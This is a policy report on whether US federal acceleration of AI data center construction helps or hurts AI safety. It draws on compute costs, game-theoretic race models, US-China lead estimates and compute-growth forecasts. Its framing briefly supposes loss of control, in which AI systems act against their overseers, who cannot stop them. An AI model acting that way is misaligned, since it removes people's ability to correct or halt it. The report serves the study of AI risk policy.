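# Whether federal acceleration of the AI compute buildout helps or hurts AI safety

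## The federal push to build AI data centers and the ways it could affect safety

Since 2025, the United States government has tried to speed up construction of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers by offering developers federal land, faster permits, help with electricity and possible financing. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this makes AI more or less dangerous. Some think it intensifies an international race and leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. Others think it keeps the most important computers within U.S. jurisdiction.

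The dispute is about compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes from specialized chips in data centers. Frontier models, those that roughly match or surpass the most capable of their time, need more of it every year. The research group Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year in its late 2025 guide, *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The construction of these data centers and their power supply is usually called the buildout.

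### What a gigawatt holds

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers, and the largest are among the biggest construction projects anywhere. According to Epoch AI, one that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will use in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and costs $32 billion. It needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years and will draw roughly as much electricity as Seattle.

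Inside an AI data center, dozens of chips share a cabinet called a rack. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, puts 72 of its Blackwell chips in a rack that draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside, which are large enough to see in satellite images.

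Companies choose where to build AI data centers mostly based on access to electricity. Distance from users hardly matters, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Companies could therefore build on another continent and still serve Americans well.

The industry measures its sites in gigawatts, which convert fairly easily into chip counts. According to Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, a one-gigawatt site holds about 3,557 racks of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, and costs up to $47 billion (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Nvidia puts 72 Rubin chips in each rack, so the site would hold about 256,000 chips and draw 3.9 kilowatts per chip, including power for cooling and everything else on the site.

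Most of the 3.9 kilowatts goes to other equipment, cooling and losses. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and losses, or 2.44 in total, which implies that a Rubin chip itself would draw about 1.6 kilowatts. These multipliers come from the older Blackwell systems, so this is only a rough check. Vera Rubin is also only just arriving. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) still relied on results from engineering samples in July 2026, so most of the data center capacity now running uses older chips. For scale, the machine that trained GPT-4 probably had 25,000 chips, each far slower than a Rubin chip. Epoch AI estimates that about 30 gigawatts would power every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025.

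### The federal offer and the private bill

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. Projects qualify if, for example, they add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or commit at least $500 million.

The order covers land, permits, power and funding. It directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to open sites to developers. It also directs agencies to exempt more kinds of work from full environmental review, put large projects on a fast-track schedule and loosen rules under the clean air and water laws. Transmission lines, gas turbines, nuclear equipment and transformers can qualify for the same treatment as the data center they feed. Financial support could come as loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or offtake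 agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The order names no sum, and all of the support depends on Congress appropriating funds.

Private companies are spending on a scale close to that of the American defense budget, which is roughly $1 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five firms expect capital spending of as much as $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. These are company-wide totals, so some of the money goes to things other than AI, but the order of magnitude is right. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion has already gone into new AI data centers.

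Most of that money buys hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database puts servers and networking at $26 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt of computing equipment. Foxconn's figures give nearly the same share, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each coming to about $32 billion of the $47 billion. Land and permits therefore affect the smaller part of the cost, though a missing permit or power line can delay all of the spending. Financing may come to matter more, because four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and some are looking to borrow.

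### What safety means, and who is arguing

In this report, AI safety means protection against three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. The second is catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon. The third is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its developer's safeguards. Data centers also raise concerns about electricity bills, water and jobs, but those require a different kind of evidence.

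Executive Order 14318 sets out the administration's position that building data centers quickly would widen the American lead in technologies it calls essential to national security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build would hand AI to authoritarian powers, but that developers must still slow the growth in their models' capabilities. Safety advocates want the government to impose the slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose domestic rules for this in *How to pace the US frontier*, and Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop data center construction until Congress passes laws that include federal review of AI products before release. Other analysts want fast construction with conditions attached. The fullest statement of their position is rebuilding.tech's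 *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, which Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote before the July 2025 order.

### Four routes from construction to safety

The buildout affects safety most directly through the pace of AI progress. More compute lets developers train larger models and run more experiments, so a faster buildout can bring AI to a given level of capability sooner. That hurts safety if safety work needs time more than it needs chips. Choe (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

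Faster building could help safety research if safety researchers are short of compute and would get a decent share of the new supply. The way developers now divide their compute makes that doubtful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a sample of what a developer's disclosure might look like, with 64 percent of compute going to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research (including safety) and 4 percent to the classifiers that screen for misuse. They propose moving compute out of capabilities research, and estimate that doing so from January 2027 could delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough. This delay would not require closing any data centers, so the number of chips is only part of what determines the pace of AI progress.

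Another worry about slowing down is compute overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that allows a sudden jump in capability when a restraint ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed. Overhang is a reason to be careful about pausing training while chips accumulate, but a much weaker reason to build faster, since slower building leaves fewer idle chips.

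Faster building could also help safety by widening the American lead over rivals, above all China. A country well ahead can use some of its lead for testing and caution, while one level with its rival may feel it cannot. For this to work, American construction has to widen the lead, American developers have to use it for safety, and the rival has to be unable to copy what they make. None of these is assured. Fist observes that American developers are also racing one another, and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure. Lifland and colleagues think the lead shrinks because Chinese companies can steal American models or distill them, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If that is right, some of the capability that the buildout adds in the United States reaches China soon afterward.

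Faster building hurts safety if it sets off race dynamics, in which competing developers or states feel pressure to cut safety effort to stay ahead. Trump has presented AI as a contest, posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 (reprinted in Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026, *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands*). Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic that month, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" because less careful people would take their place if they stopped. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. A federal program that announces a race to build does not make such a deal easier to reach, though a large American lead might give China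 a reason to sign one.

Chips on American soil fall under American law. This gives US officials oversight leverage, meaning the practical ability to inspect, test, restrict or stop AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) warned that large computing sites could move offshore and weaken that leverage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made a similar point about power shortages and slow permits. Datta's *Compute in America* blames permits more than any lack of energy.

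This argument works if companies would otherwise have built abroad and if Washington would use the leverage it gained. Few countries could host the whole buildout. According to Epoch AI, American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 25 percent of Japan's power generation, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. But many countries could host a site or two, and the site that trains the next frontier model matters most. The Sanders bill would address the risk of companies moving abroad by banning exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The federal program could even harm safety if it drew a site away from a country with stricter AI rules than the United States.

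Of the ways the federal push could affect safety, only conditions on support involve the government bargaining with developers. In return for a federal site or loan, a developer could accept a safety condition, such as a duty to test its models or address dangerous capabilities, or a security condition, which would require it to protect the site, its chips or its model weights from theft or sabotage. President Joe Biden's White House set up such an exchange in January 2025, offering federal land to developers who would pay all their own costs, tighten laboratory security and evaluate their models for national security risks. The July 2025 order revoked it.

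Fist argues on economic grounds for attaching conditions to federal help. A firm that pays for protection against state-backed hackers falls behind competitors that do not, and federal help can make up the difference. This works only if the help is worth having and officials can check that the firm has kept its promises. The approach does harm when the government hands over land and permits for nothing, because it gives up something it could have traded for commitments. If the conditions are too heavy, developers build on private land instead and take on no duties.

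### Compared with what?

Companies were building AI data centers before the federal program began and would continue without it. The useful measure of the program's effect is therefore additionality, or how much of an outcome would not have happened without the federal action. Attributing every chip on a federal site to the program would exaggerate both its harms and its benefits.

The safety effect of a one-gigawatt site on a military base, with its 256,000 chips, depends on what the company would have built without the federal program. If it would have built the same site on a Texas ranch in the same year, the program has not changed the pace of AI development, the US lead or the country where the chips are, so any safety duty in the lease is pure gain. If the ranch site would have taken a year longer, the chips arrive a year early, which hurts safety by speeding up AI development but may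 help by extending the US lead. If the company would have built in the Persian Gulf in the same year, the program adds nothing to the world's compute but gives Washington more leverage.

Critics who worry about pace assume that without federal help the compute would have been built later or never. Defenders who stress location assume it would have been built on time somewhere else. Both can be partly right across many sites, but a single gigawatt can't be counted in full toward both arguments.

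Officials can attach strong conditions to federal help mostly where its additionality is highest, meaning where it speeds up construction the most. A company that barely needs the help will not accept much in return for it, while one that needs it badly might accept strong conditions, but then the help is also what brings its data center forward.

It is hard to say in advance how much the program will speed up the buildout. Fist wrote that "given enough time, market forces will solve many of these issues", which suggests that federal action largely affects when data centers get built. Some of the bottlenecks are physical. The world's largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030 when he wrote, so a rule that moves a data center up the queue for a turbine moves another buyer down. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) looked at the early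 record in July 2026 and found that control of a federal site can remove one bottleneck, but leasing, environmental review, power supply, grid connection, financing and construction all remain.

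## What formal models of AI races predict

A faster buildout could widen the American lead or mostly make rivals hurry, depending on how each side reacts to the other. Game theorists have worked on this problem for AI since at least 2013. They specify the players, their choices, and how much each player values each outcome. Then they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

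Few of these models deal with data centers, but most include the size of the leader's advantage and how much each side minds losing, and the buildout could change both.

### A lead divided by enmity

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford that describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

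A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its choice depends on when the laggard would cut corners to overtake it. If the leader picks s, the laggard wins only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, so winning this way is worth about s − Δ. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. Cutting corners therefore pays if

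s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would skimp on safety to overtake it, and a lower level would add risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without this derivation.

The table below applies the formula to a buildout, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

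| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| US builds, China does not respond | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| US builds, China matches it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| US builds, China does not match it, enmity rises | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| US builds, China matches it, enmity rises | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

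At the starting point, the laggard has no reason to try to win, because it would have to drop its safety to just under 0.2, and accepting defeat is also worth 0.2 to it (0.5 × 0.4). Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so a lead that grows by half does not improve safety if enmity also grows by half, here from 0.5 to 0.75. People who favor fast construction are making a claim about the lead, while people who worry about race dynamics are making one about enmity and whether the rival will build too.

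The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams, wherever they are. If both are American, a lead over China does not enter the formula, which is Fist's point about American developers racing one another. More teams also make things worse. If enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five. Federal help that brings new developers to the frontier would therefore add risk that helping existing frontier developers would not. There are quite a few possible entrants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

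Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In the same setting, the risk is one half when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and two thirds when all capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to drop its precautions than one that doesn't know where its rival stands.

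### Luck, and laggards who gamble

In the Oxford model the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a higher score only raises a state's chance of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins about 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 88 percent of the time when it is 10.

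"Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners on safety. It also qualifies the finding in "Racing to the Precipice" that races become more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety. Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

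It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and training a larger model with more chips fits that description fairly well. If so, compute-driven progress is near the dangerous end, and the danger grows when the two sides are close and anyone can count their data centers from satellite images. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that risk falls when capability matters more than corner-cutting, so if chips largely decide who wins, a developer gains little by skipping tests.

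Both of those models are about a single choice of safety level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning to use it safely. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up, so a clear lead protects everyone. If enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, it deploys early anyway, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The safety case for using the buildout to widen the American lead therefore depends on a wide lead or a less hostile rival, since a modest lead over a capable, hostile rival could be more dangerous than a tie.

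The same authors find that making a technology safer can sometimes backfire, because states then feel free to deploy more powerful versions of it. They expect this only when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest versions, but it is still a reason not to count extra compute for safety research as a pure gain.

### When rivals could slow down together

The models discussed so far assume that the players race and examine how careful they are. Models from 2026 let the players slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

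The firms do better by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety does, if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the growth they would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits would grow by 30 percent a year if both raced, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms could. Pacing then means giving up 15 points of growth a year, so it is better for both firms if racing carries a steady disaster risk above about 15 percent a year. Even then they may race, because both racing and pacing are equilibria over a middle range of risk. Below that range only racing is an equilibrium, and above it only pacing is.

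In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a faster buildout makes pacing harder to reach if it raises the firms' top speed without speeding up safety. Pacing then means giving up more growth, so firms have less reason to agree to it at a given level of risk. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm whose internal progress stays hidden until release can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and is therefore more tempted to break an understanding. More knowledge helps in this model because it lets each side check on the other, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

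*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities). Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of expert opinion. When the states are nearly level and moderately afraid of catastrophe, both race even though they expect it to end badly. As their fear grows, both come to prefer a joint pause, though each needs to trust the other to keep it. In another case, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. So a larger American lead could make it rational for the United States to slow down without making it rational for China.

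The boldest estimates come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which the economist Gan (2026) models three labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the labs race, and 69 months with about a 4 percent chance if a common rule limits how much compute they all use for capability research.

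Gan calls these numbers a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months depend on the assumption that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Because of that growth, a lab that halves the share of compute it uses for capability research delays the end point only from 18 months to 22. Gan's formula implies that reaching 69 months would require cutting capability research from half of all compute to roughly 0.06 percent, which is closer to a halt than a slowdown. Because the model fixes the growth of compute in advance, it also does not directly show what a faster buildout would do.

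Some of the model's comparisons are more useful than its totals. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for every lab, because the others slow down only partway in response. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety while still racing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. A safety condition on one developer's federal site would have the same weakness if it covered testing but not pace.

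These models all assume that having more total compute does not speed up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh have safety advance at a fixed speed, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a fixed rate of safety learning that is the same for both sides. Gan lets a lab learn faster by giving safety a larger share of its compute, but not by having more compute in total. Delay is valuable in all three partly because of this assumption. In a model where a shortage of chips limits safety research, a faster buildout might help.

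The models can therefore indicate the direction of an effect, but they are a poor guide to its size. If their assumptions hold, they can show that safety falls when enmity (e) rises, or that a matched buildout gains nothing. Capability in these models has no unit, so nobody knows whether a gigawatt adds 0.1 or 0.001 to Δ, and nobody has measured e.

### How people behave when they fall behind

Real decision-makers may not calculate like the players in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum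 of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that a higher limit would make people more careful and that cautious people would choose safety more often. The data supported neither prediction. People chose the unsafe option about as often at 90 percent as at 60. Looking for other patterns afterward, the researchers found that a player whose rival had just made an unsafe choice had roughly 1.8 times the odds of making one too. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

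This fits the idea that competitors take fewer risks when they are ahead and more when they are behind, but it is weak evidence about governments. The researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides. People would probably take even less care when others share the harm.

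### Whether the race is a trap

Other, less mathematical arguments concern whether racing makes sense even for a purely self-interested state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence: that the first state to get it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If both are true, a state about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. They also think that racing makes a state more likely to lose control of what it builds and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the case for racing defeats itself and that states should want a verifiable agreement instead.

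In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe states as facing a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the prisoner's dilemma model on other grounds, arguing that its supporters overrate the prize for winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

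Katzke and Futerman do not propose that one country stop alone, which would face the fair and common objection that it gives the advantage to countries that continue. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's proposal is verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But Gan points out that labs use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. The sites in the federal program are commercial data centers of this kind, so counting buildings would not be enough, and an inspector would need to know how the chips are being used.

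*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence rather than trust. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers could keep the United States and China cooperating, because each would expect the other to wreck any attempt to break away.

The main difficulty is that each side has to notice the attempt in time. Each can easily see the other's data centers but not the models inside them, and hidden progress is what makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Federal security conditions that make data centers hard to sabotage would also remove some of the threat on which this kind of deterrence depends.

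### How large the American lead is

Much in the formal models depends on the size of the lead, which people can observe at least roughly. According to Epoch AI, every AI model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap looks shorter in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with freely downloadable weights take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On December 3, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

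Such figures vary widely with each release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the release, noted that the model cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December 4 the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, because American companies had released newer models. For a few weeks, then, the second-best team by this measure was Chinese. At other times it has been American, so the lead over China has not been the one that counts in Armstrong's formula.

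The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. That suggests public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a gap of only 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is much stronger, so that result is already out of date.

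A lead of three to ten months is real, but shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States used all of it for caution, it would lose first place. The American lead may be larger than it appears from released models, since companies hold stronger ones internally, but a rival can also erase a lead quickly by copying a model.

Spending has not obviously widened the American lead over China so far. DW, the German broadcaster, describes China moving from as much as five years behind to a few months behind while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Compute may still contribute to the lead, because China might have caught up completely if American companies had not spent that money, and many of the largest American sites are still under construction. But the narrowing gap makes it hard to assume that each new gigawatt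 adds proportionally to the lead.

### Whether China is running the same race

Which row of the table applies depends on whether China would respond to a faster American buildout with one of its own. The evidence is thin, but it points more toward China setting its policy independently. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2022, Beijing launched a national program to move computing to the country's western provinces. Both came well before Trump's July 2025 order.

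The clearest Chinese reaction to American policy has been to export controls on chips. According to DW, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips focused on open models built on "good enough" technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the two countries' AI strategies as divergent, though the commission, which advises Congress, also sees the countries as locked in a contest. Some Chinese companies do talk as if they are racing. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But that is a company's plan, and Wu's American counterparts were spending more.

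If China's buildout mostly follows its own plans, the argument that the federal program spurs China to build is weaker. The argument for the program that the United States needs to hurry is also weaker, because a rival with other priorities is less likely to seize a decisive advantage during an American slowdown.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the AI race is partly rhetoric. In his view, American officials and companies talk about a race to superintelligence, but the Chinese government shows little sign of taking part in one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite his 2018 work with Stephen Cave among studies warning that talk of a race can undermine cooperation on responsible AI.

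Chinese and American developers compete on the same benchmarks, and Chinese commentary on Kimi K3.1 Pro celebrates it with the English words "China is back". But formal models treat a commercial contest for customers very differently from a contest between states in which the loser ends up subordinate. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. They also stress that states act on what they perceive, so a government that keeps announcing a winner-take-all race could bring about the behavior it describes.

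Federal agencies can easily offer land and faster permits without calling AI a race. In Armstrong's formula, that would increase the lead while keeping enmity closer to its current level. It is uncertain how much difference avoiding the word would make, since Chinese officials can see how many data centers the United States is building.

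## What forecasts say about faster and slower compute growth

The race models don't specify how much capability each gigawatt adds. Forecasters have tried to estimate this by charting what AI systems can do against the compute behind them. They use these charts to estimate timelines, meaning how soon AI will reach a given level of capability, and how many months a change in compute growth would add or remove. Their estimates depend heavily on whether better algorithms require more chips.

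### Hardware, algorithms and effective compute

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Forecasters multiply the amount of compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. A developer that quadruples its hardware and finds methods three times as efficient raises its effective compute 12-fold.

"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware, including better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's published model design and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better design raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little under 2-fold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the stage in which a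 model learns to predict text. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and estimates that include this later stage are higher.

In an illustrative case, hardware grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A 100-fold gain then takes ln 100 ÷ ln 12, or about 1.85 years. If hardware growth falls to 2-fold, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and the same gain takes about 2.57 years. The delay is under nine months despite the large cut in hardware growth, because algorithms still improve 3-fold a year.

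A one-time addition of chips matters even less. If a policy adds 10 percent to total compute once and leaves the growth rate alone, a given level of capability arrives about two weeks sooner (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 12 of a year). Moving the date by a full year would require a one-time change that multiplied or divided the hardware by 12. Federal action might add 10 percent or far less, depending on what companies would have built anyway.

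### When algorithms need chips too

The weak point of this arithmetic is that it treats algorithmic progress as free. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a forecast with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. In it, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more experimental compute, and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find. While compute grows steadily, the equation settles into a simple rule:

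growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. One estimate of the ratio λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, which implies that algorithms would improve almost as fast as compute grows, and that their progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

In the illustrative case, hardware growth drops from 4-fold to 2-fold, which halves its exponential growth rate. Under the rule, algorithmic improvement also slows, from 3-fold a year to about 1.7-fold.

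| Hardware growth per year | Years to a 100-fold gain if algorithms always improve 3-fold | Years to a 100-fold gain if algorithms speed up and slow down with hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 4-fold | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 2-fold | 2.57 | 3.71 |

In the last column, the slowdown delays the date by about 22 months. The one-time 10 percent addition also has a larger effect, bringing the date forward by about three and a half weeks, because the extra chips speed up research as well as training. Faster growth shifts the date less than slower growth does. Going from 4-fold to 5-fold growth brings it forward by two or three months.

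### A forecast from OpenAI's own spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to real systems by measuring capability with the time horizon, which the evaluation organization METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady exponential rate. If both grew steadily and algorithms depend on compute, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

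Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same methods at several sizes, which isolates the effect of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon roughly 2.8-fold, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope fitted the data well in both families, though the gains leveled off somewhat at the largest sizes. The researchers do not consider two families decisive, and they measured Llama less carefully than METR usually measures models.

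They then used OpenAI's projections, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. Under those projections, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen after the slowdown begins. Week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would be delayed by only two years, or by seven if the leveling-off in the test data is real.

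These are the largest delays in the literature, partly because of the assumptions behind them. Anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would also look proportional to the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether accounting for researchers changes the result and found that it changes little. With OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

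The biggest assumption is that compute stays the bottleneck in research. That rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress becomes self-sustaining without more chips. METR took a milder view in a 2025 paper, expecting limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this. METR also expected AI to automate a good deal of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

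### Progress has outrun the compute trend

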